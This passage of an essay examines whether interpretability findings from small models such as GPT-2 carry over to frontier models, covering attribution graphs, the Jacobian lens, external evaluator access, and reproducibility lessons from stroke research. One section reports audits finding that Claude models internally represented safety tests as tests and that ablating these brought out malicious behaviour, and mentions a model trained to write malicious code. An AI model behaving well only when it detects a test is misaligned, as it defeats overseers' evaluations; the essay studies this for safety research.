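4. They test the resulting graph by changing the same features in the original model.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions in step 3 simply add up. The contribution of feature i to feature j is

aᵢ × wᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is how active feature i is, and wᵢⱼ is the total strength of the direct connections from i to j.

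When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Haiku produced "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

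Step 4 is essential because the replacement model could reach the same answer as Haiku in a different way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* therefore treats the graphs as hypotheses to test and refine. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are mostly successes, so they provide little evidence about how Haiku handles the prompts on which the method failed.

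Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also cannot explain why a head attends where it does, which is a large part of what researchers discovered in small models. The method is therefore least able to confirm the best-known small-model circuits. An induction head is defined by how it finds the right earlier token, and the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work by redirecting the name-mover heads' attention. An attribution graph could show that Claude copied "Mary" from earlier in the sentence, but not whether it found the name by the same steps as GPT-2 small.

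Using this method, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does. Someone who measured only the smaller model would have been right that shared features exist but would have underestimated how widely the larger model reuses them.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a way to read concepts that a model represents internally but does not write (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The method corrects the logit lens for changes between layers.

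The correction is a matrix J for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final layer at position t′, which is the same position or a later one. The researchers average over positions and a thousand prompts, which leaves the effect that an activation tends to have in general. They then calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary:

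scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U contains the model's stored vectors for the tokens, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. If J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged, the formula is the ordinary logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. Across several similar tasks, the lens tended to show the intended concept more often in larger models. This is a reason not to assume that a frontier system's silent reasoning has the same limits as a small model's.

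To test whether Claude uses what the lens reads, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". They also split the model's full representation of each concept into the part that the lens captures and the remainder. The captured part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. Small-model researchers who judge a direction by how much of the activation it explains could easily dismiss the part that had the larger effect on the answer here.

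The lens seems to miss some of the ways a model uses a fact. *J-Space*, an explanation of the work, describes an experiment that altered Claude's representation of the language of a Spanish passage. Claude then answered "Victor Hugo" to a question that depended on the language, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. The lens accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It works only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, although extensions exist for longer phrases. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant but warns against reading too much into explanations devised after the results were known.

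The logit lens, which researchers first used on GPT-2, partly carries over to Claude. It agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers but is less reliable earlier in the network. The Jacobian lens has carried over less well from Claude to GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie in the remaining layer. This doesn't refute the experiments on Claude, which tested the lens by intervening. But researchers who had tried the idea only on GPT-2 might well have abandoned it.

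### What developers find before release

Anthropic now uses interpretability when deciding whether a model is safe to release. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April 2026, the company examined what happened inside the model when it misbehaved, using sparse autoencoders, directions that represent emotions, and a tool that describes activations in words. Anthropic had first shown that sparse autoencoders could work on a one-layer transformer, so the method has carried over from a very small model to a frontier one. However, the system card's analyses concern concepts that matter to safety, and using the same method on both models is no evidence that they have a mechanism in common.

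Checks on Claude have found internal representations of being tested, which small models gave little reason to expect. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool for putting activations into words found cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" with the Jacobian lens during some safety tests. Ablating these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. A low rate of misbehaviour in a test may therefore result from the model representing the situation as a test. A small model that never does this would be a poor guide to how a frontier system behaves in the same test.

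The lens also revealed words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. That success is less informative, because planted behaviours are often easier to find than natural ones.

### Who can look?

A developer's interpretability staff can intervene on its models' activations, as far as their time and computing budget allow. Outsiders have much less access, although it grew in late 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that external evaluators had often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

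Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, including the architecture of its models, which outsiders would need to judge how closely a small model resembles Claude.

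These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR was free to say so and to publish its main conclusions about risk.

OpenAI chose four organisations for the pilot programme it announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

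| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers? | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training checkpoints and relevant training data |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Model internals |
| METR | Did OpenAI's tests miss misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from that run |
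| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning and selected internal tests |

Goodfire's assignment is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards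 yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Everyone else has to use open-weight models, and even these can be too large to run. Most independent researchers can't run R1, so Goodfire published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Outsiders can also download *Jacobian Lens*, a collection of lenses already fitted to specific models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train models to compute in simpler steps that are easier to trace. Researchers would still have to show that an ordinary model performs a task in the same way.

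### How much of the circle remains?

A developer's staff can now often establish a claim directly in their own frontier model, which the extrapolator's circle assumes researchers cannot do. They can treat a circuit found in Pythia as a hypothesis, look for its critical stages in their model and intervene on them. They can also repeat the experiment on an exact copy of the model, which removes the differences between individuals that complicate medical trials.

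Experiments on frontier systems can still establish only a limited amount. If swapping one representation for another changes the model's answer as predicted, that shows the representation affects the answer, but other routes may affect it too. Attribution graphs did not give a satisfying explanation for most of the prompts tried. The results also go out of date. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a current commercial model when Lindsey and colleagues studied it, but applying their findings to a Claude model of late 2026 is another extrapolation, though a much shorter one than from GPT-2.

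Outsiders gain less, because they can't test a small-model finding directly on a frontier system. They can test it on a large open-weight model, which is a closer match, but they must then extrapolate from the result or rely on what the frontier developer publishes. Embedded assessors could check some of those publications, but so far their assignments mostly concern how models behave and how well companies monitor them. Only Goodfire's assignment centres on what happens inside the network.

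## What tests would make extrapolation from small models more reliable?

Outsiders mostly have to infer how a frontier system works from models whose internals they can inspect. Stroke researchers have spent more than 25 years trying to make a similar inference more reliable, with mixed results. Language model developers already predict some properties of large models from small ones, and their methods suggest how to design a better test of a mechanism.

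### Guidelines for animal research

In 1999 academics and drug companies formed a group called STAIR to improve animal research on stroke. *Quest for Quality in Translational Stroke Research* lists its first recommendations, which included testing several doses, defining when treatment must begin, blinding the experimenters, and measuring both brain damage and behaviour. The group updated the recommendations in 2009. According to *Comorbidity and age in the modelling of stroke*, they also cover randomisation, sex differences, and testing in a second species and in animals with other illnesses.

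Some of these measures improve internal validity, or whether a result is true of the animals in the experiment. Others, such as using a second species, concern external validity, or whether the result holds beyond those animals. The separate ARRIVE guidelines, from 2010, cover what a paper on animal experiments should report.

*Procedural and Methodological Quality in Preclinical Stroke Research* (Friedrich, Lindauer and Höllig, 2022) compared 100 papers from 2009 with 100 from 2019, all of which used the same method of causing a stroke in rats.

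| What the paper reported | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to groups | 39% | 73% |
| Calculating the sample size in advance | 1% | 7% |
| Monitoring body temperature | 74% | 52% |
| Monitoring blood pressure | 22% | 6% |

*PRIMED2 Preclinical Evidence Scoring Tool to Assess Readiness for Translation* credits STAIR, ARRIVE and similar tools with substantially improving study quality. The rise in randomisation fits that view, but the fall in monitoring does not. Comparing two years also can't show that these tools caused either change, because much else also changed, including the share of these studies conducted in China, which rose from 25% to 67%.

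Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether requesting a checklist improves the reporting of animal research. *PLOS ONE* randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups and asked authors in one group to complete an ARRIVE checklist, but nobody checked their answers against the manuscripts. No accepted paper in either group met every requirement, and reporting improved on only one of the 38 items, how the animals were kept. Hair and colleagues contrast this with a mandatory checklist at ten *Nature* journals, after which reporting improved significantly more than at comparable journals. Advice to interpretability researchers to use more seeds or more varied prompts may similarly have little effect unless journals and conferences enforce it.

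### Animal experiments run like a clinical trial

The US National Institutes of Health funded a more ambitious reform, the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN). Six laboratories followed a common protocol with 2,615 mice and rats (Lyden and colleagues, 2023, *A multi-laboratory preclinical trial in rodents to assess treatment candidates*). They tested five drugs and remote ischaemic conditioning, which briefly restricts the blood supply elsewhere in the body in the hope of protecting the brain (*Evolving Clinical–Translational Investigations of Cerebroprotection in Ischemic Stroke*).

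Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions*, explain the safeguards:

- A coordinating centre that performed no surgery assigned the treatments at random and analysed all the results.
- The centre supplied the drugs in identical vials, so the surgeons could not tell them apart.
- Reviewers who did not know the treatments assessed 9,274 videos of behaviour and 3,652 brain scans.
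- Every animal wore a bar-coded ear tag from the day it arrived, so nobody could leave it out of the results unnoticed.
- The researchers chose the main outcome, a behavioural test after 30 days, and the thresholds for dropping a treatment in advance.

The network began with healthy young mice, then added old mice, obese mice, rats with high blood pressure and healthy young rats. It tested the six treatments in four stages, dropping none after the first, three after the second and two after the third. Only uric acid passed the last stage.

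In *Uric Acid Stroke Cerebroprotection Transcended Sex, Age, and Comorbidities*, Patel, Kumskova and colleagues analysed 687 animals and found that uric acid had a small benefit. The probability that a treated animal did better on the main test than an untreated one was 0.56, where 0.5 would mean no effect. More treated animals survived, and the results held across species, sexes, ages and illnesses, but brain scans showed no difference. Patel and colleagues consider uric acid promising enough for further human trials, while Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the network's investigators wanted more animal studies first.

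SPAN has not yet shown that stricter animal experiments predict human results better. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes an earlier human trial in which uric acid made no overall difference. The drug appeared to help 45 patients whose clots doctors had also removed mechanically, but the researchers picked out this subgroup only afterwards. Another trial in such patients was planned.

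Strict experiments can also disagree. *Multicenter Translational Trial of Remote Ischemic Conditioning in Acute Ischemic Stroke* used 164 rodents in seven laboratories to test the conditioning treatment that SPAN had dropped. After 48 hours, 55% of the treated animals had a good outcome, compared with 36% of the others. The results may differ because SPAN measured its main outcome after 30 days, by which time an early benefit might have disappeared.

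There is better evidence that multi-laboratory experiments find smaller effects. *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* compared 16 multi-laboratory studies with 100 single-laboratory studies of the same treatments. The multi-laboratory studies took more precautions against bias, and their effects were 0.72 standard deviations smaller on average. Bias or local conditions therefore probably explain some of the effects that single laboratories report. A team that finds a circuit with its own prompts and thresholds could overstate the circuit's effect in the same way.

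### Predicting a large model's loss and learning rate

Language model developers extrapolate from small models whenever they plan a large one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that developers can typically train a frontier model only once at full size, so they must choose its settings beforehand.

One method is to fit a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's loss to its size, data or computation. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use this simple version:

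L(C) = A/C^α + E

C is the computation used in training, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how much the developer used. A and α determine how quickly the rest of the loss falls as C increases.

Suppose that runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. The loss falls by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the reducible loss. This gives A = 1, E = 2 and α ≈ 0.1, and the curve predicts a loss of 2.51 at 1,000 units. The perfect fit is not evidence for the curve, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can match any three losses that fall by shrinking amounts, so the run at 1,000 units is the first test.

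Developers can also transfer the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high, and the model learns too little if it is too low. In 2021 Yang and colleagues proposed rules, known as μP, for adjusting the rate to a network's width (the number of dimensions in its layers). A developer can then find the best rate on a narrow model and calculate the rate for a wide one.

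Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, explain the idea with a simple relation for each layer:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio compares how strongly an update acts on the layer's inputs with how strongly the existing weights do. μP assumes that this ratio grows with the square root of the width. In a network m times as wide, the relative change in weights must be √m times smaller to keep the change in output the same. With Adam, a standard optimiser, this means dividing the learning rate by m. If the best learning rate is 0.004 at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at 4,096.

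Kosson and colleagues measured the ratio while training models with the Llama design and found that the assumption held only briefly before the ratio fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. Both then needed the same relative change in weights. The learning rate still transferred well with a form of weight decay that cancels μP's adjustment later in training. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also reports good transfer even though the theory's assumptions do not hold.

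A prediction can be reliable even if the theory behind it is wrong, but then the theory is a poor guide to where the prediction will fail. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* found that longer training runs need a lower learning rate, which μP's adjustment for width does not provide. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that μP worked for wider image models but not for a much deeper one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes extensions of μP to deeper models and mixtures of experts. Kosson and colleagues think some commercial models probably use similar rules, noting, for instance, that the GPT-4 report cites a μP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote.

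Both methods use models of different sizes that otherwise follow much the same recipe. They predict a quantity that means the same thing at every size and either changes smoothly or, after the right adjustment, stays fixed. The developer also has to commit to a prediction before the large run, and a wrong prediction could waste a great deal of money.

Few circuits come with a quantity that researchers can extrapolate across model sizes. One candidate is how much few-shot accuracy drops when induction heads are removed. Yin and Steinhardt found that this drop shrinks with size in models of up to seven billion parameters. Researchers could fit that trend and publish a prediction for a 70-billion-parameter model before testing it.

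### When small runs pick the wrong winner

Magnusson and colleagues tested how often small models lead developers to choose the wrong training dataset. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. They then used the small models to predict which of two datasets would produce the 1-billion-parameter model that scored better on ten question-answering benchmarks.

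Choosing the dataset that did better at 150 million parameters was correct about 80% of the time, and the smaller models needed only about 2% of the computation. But 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so an 80% success rate means about 60 wrong choices.

Comparing two datasets before their curves cross can lead to the wrong choice. In this made-up example, dataset B follows the scaling law above.

| Computation | Loss with dataset A | Loss with dataset B |
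|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.65 | 2.64 |
| 1,000 | 2.56 | 2.51 |

A developer who stopped at 10 units would choose A, which is worse at 1,000. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight scaling-law methods, which fit a curve to each dataset and so could avoid this mistake, but none made better decisions than the simple ranking for the same amount of computation. Random variation may be part of the reason. With some datasets, the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points across seeds, and similar noise in the small runs can change a fitted curve enough to reverse the prediction.

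The choice of benchmark also mattered. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models predicted the winner with a hundred-thousandth of the target run's computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, runs much smaller than the target run were uninformative. Small models also often gave better predictions when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. A small model may give the right answer more and more probability while still answering wrongly, and a count misses this progress.

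Interpretability researchers lose information in a similar way when they report only that a circuit passed a threshold, such as 80% faithfulness. Scores of 95%, 90% and 82% in three increasingly large models would all pass, but the decline suggests that the circuit may fall below the threshold at the next size.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

A description of a circuit is a simplified model of the network, and it may match the network on the inputs researchers used but fail on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small transformers that learned to close brackets correctly. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

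The researchers simplified the attention head in the second layer by compressing its keys and queries. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions often differed, so someone who relied on it would have underestimated the original.

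Another simplification had the opposite fault. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, instead of spreading some attention over others. The simplified version matched the original on new arrangements of brackets, but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training. Matching the original on one kind of new input therefore did not guarantee matching it on another.

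Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in four-layer models trained on Java code. Compressing the attention heads changed more predictions in other programming languages than in Java. The difference was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. The most sensitive head appeared to be an induction head. When the researchers compressed it, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in other languages.

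These networks were very small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. But if a description of a network fails on new inputs to that same network, it is a poor basis for predictions about a larger one. Lieberum and colleagues found this problem in Chinchilla, where their compressed heads worked with the letters A to D but much less well with random letters.

### A protocol for entity binding

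Entity binding means keeping track of which object belongs to which person or place. Rai and colleagues tested it with prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about one. For example, if the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "key". Prakash and colleagues had studied the task in 2024, as had Gur-Arieh and colleagues in 2025, whose study Rai and colleagues cite as evidence that models use more than one mechanism for entity binding.

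Their results support this. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a circuit using prompts that ask about the first object in the list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. The further apart two positions were in the list, the fewer connections their circuits shared. They also compared versions of the task that differed in other ways, such as wording. Across Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 28 of 101 pairs.

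Now suppose that researchers find a circuit in a one-billion-parameter model that seems to retrieve an object by its box's position in the list. They could test whether larger models use it as follows:

1. State the claim and the models it is about. For example, "In open chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, this circuit has a faithfulness of at least 0.8 on lists of up to eight objects." A claim that such models merely contain similar heads would need less evidence.
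2. Repeat the experiment with different seeds, sizes and model families. The differences between seeds show how much variation to expect from chance alone. The smallest model must be able to do the task, which probably rules out GPT-2 small. Rai and colleagues used only models with reasonable accuracy on a task and report no entity-binding results for it.
3. Publish a prediction for a larger model that nobody on the team has examined. It should give a range for the score and say what would count as failure.
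4. Compare the stages most likely to differ, as in comparative process tracing. Here, that might be the stage at which the model turns "box D" into a position in the list.
5. Try new inputs, such as longer lists, different wording, or people and their belongings instead of boxes.
6. Publish the result even if the prediction fails, and include any models in which the search found nothing.

The prediction in step 3 should also beat one made without the small model. Shao and colleagues could tell how much their smaller model contributed only because they also tried an untrained version of their method and shuffled the smaller model's scores.

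SPAN suggests two further precautions. One team could make the prediction, and a second team that hasn't seen it could search for the circuit in the larger model. Researchers choose the prompts, the ablation method and the threshold, and if they know the prediction, they may unconsciously favour choices that confirm it. Researchers could also test the claim in stages, starting with the models that need the least compute, and drop it if the results fall below a threshold set in advance.

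### How much do ten successes show?

Suppose the circuit passes the test in all ten model families that researchers try. If a share p of all such families lacks the circuit, and the ten are an independent random sample, the probability of ten successes is (1 − p)^10. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes the probability 5%:

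p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Even after ten successes out of ten, the circuit could be missing from about a quarter of families.

| Families tested, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 26% is an upper limit, and the best estimate is lower. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would now give the next family an 11 in 12 (92%) chance of having the circuit. But a single failure among the ten would raise the upper limit to 39%.

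Extra seeds and sizes from one family add much less information about other families. If the results of n models from the same family have a correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. The 36 Pythia models that Trott compared would count as only about two if r were 0.5. They are still useful for estimating variation within the family. Different families aren't fully independent either, because developers train on much of the same web text and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models.

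The calculation also applies only to families like those in the sample. If researchers test only open models, 59 successes don't put a 5% upper limit on the failure rate among closed systems, which may differ in design and have had much more reinforcement learning. Testing more open models would not solve this. Researchers would need to test closed systems directly or find evidence that the differences don't affect the mechanism, which is the purpose of step 4.

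### Why not test the large model directly?

If Anthropic wants to know how Claude keeps track of objects in boxes, its researchers can intervene on Claude. That would be simpler than studying ten other model families, and a well-designed experiment on the target model is better evidence than any number of experiments on smaller models.

Anthropic's researchers have direct access to their models, which outsiders lack, but they would still need part of the protocol. They would have to define the claim, try new inputs and report failures, because a circuit can fail even within a single model, as one did in Qwen2.5-7B when the question was about a different object. A direct test also covers only the model they examine, while a prediction that has held across several sizes and families gives some idea of what to expect from the next model before anyone has trained it.

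The computation these tests need depends mainly on what they measure. Trott ran all 36 models on a 2022 Mac laptop, but they were small and the study only measured where heads attend. Searching for circuits takes far more computation. Training new models with several seeds takes even more, although other researchers can reuse the models once they are released. Magnusson and colleagues, for example, released the 1,050 models in DataDecide.

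Patrick Lyden, who led SPAN, called its approach "feasible, practical, and less expensive than doing things the wrong way" (Borfitz, 2023, *Multi-Lab Preclinical Model Aims To Solve The Reproducibility Crisis*). In medicine, a misleading animal result can lead to a large and expensive human trial. A wrong claim about a circuit usually has few consequences for its discoverers, because nobody tests most such claims in a frontier system. Researchers exploring a new circuit in GPT-2 can reasonably skip most of the protocol, but it is worth following when somebody plans to rely on the claim, for example to build a monitor for a deployed model.
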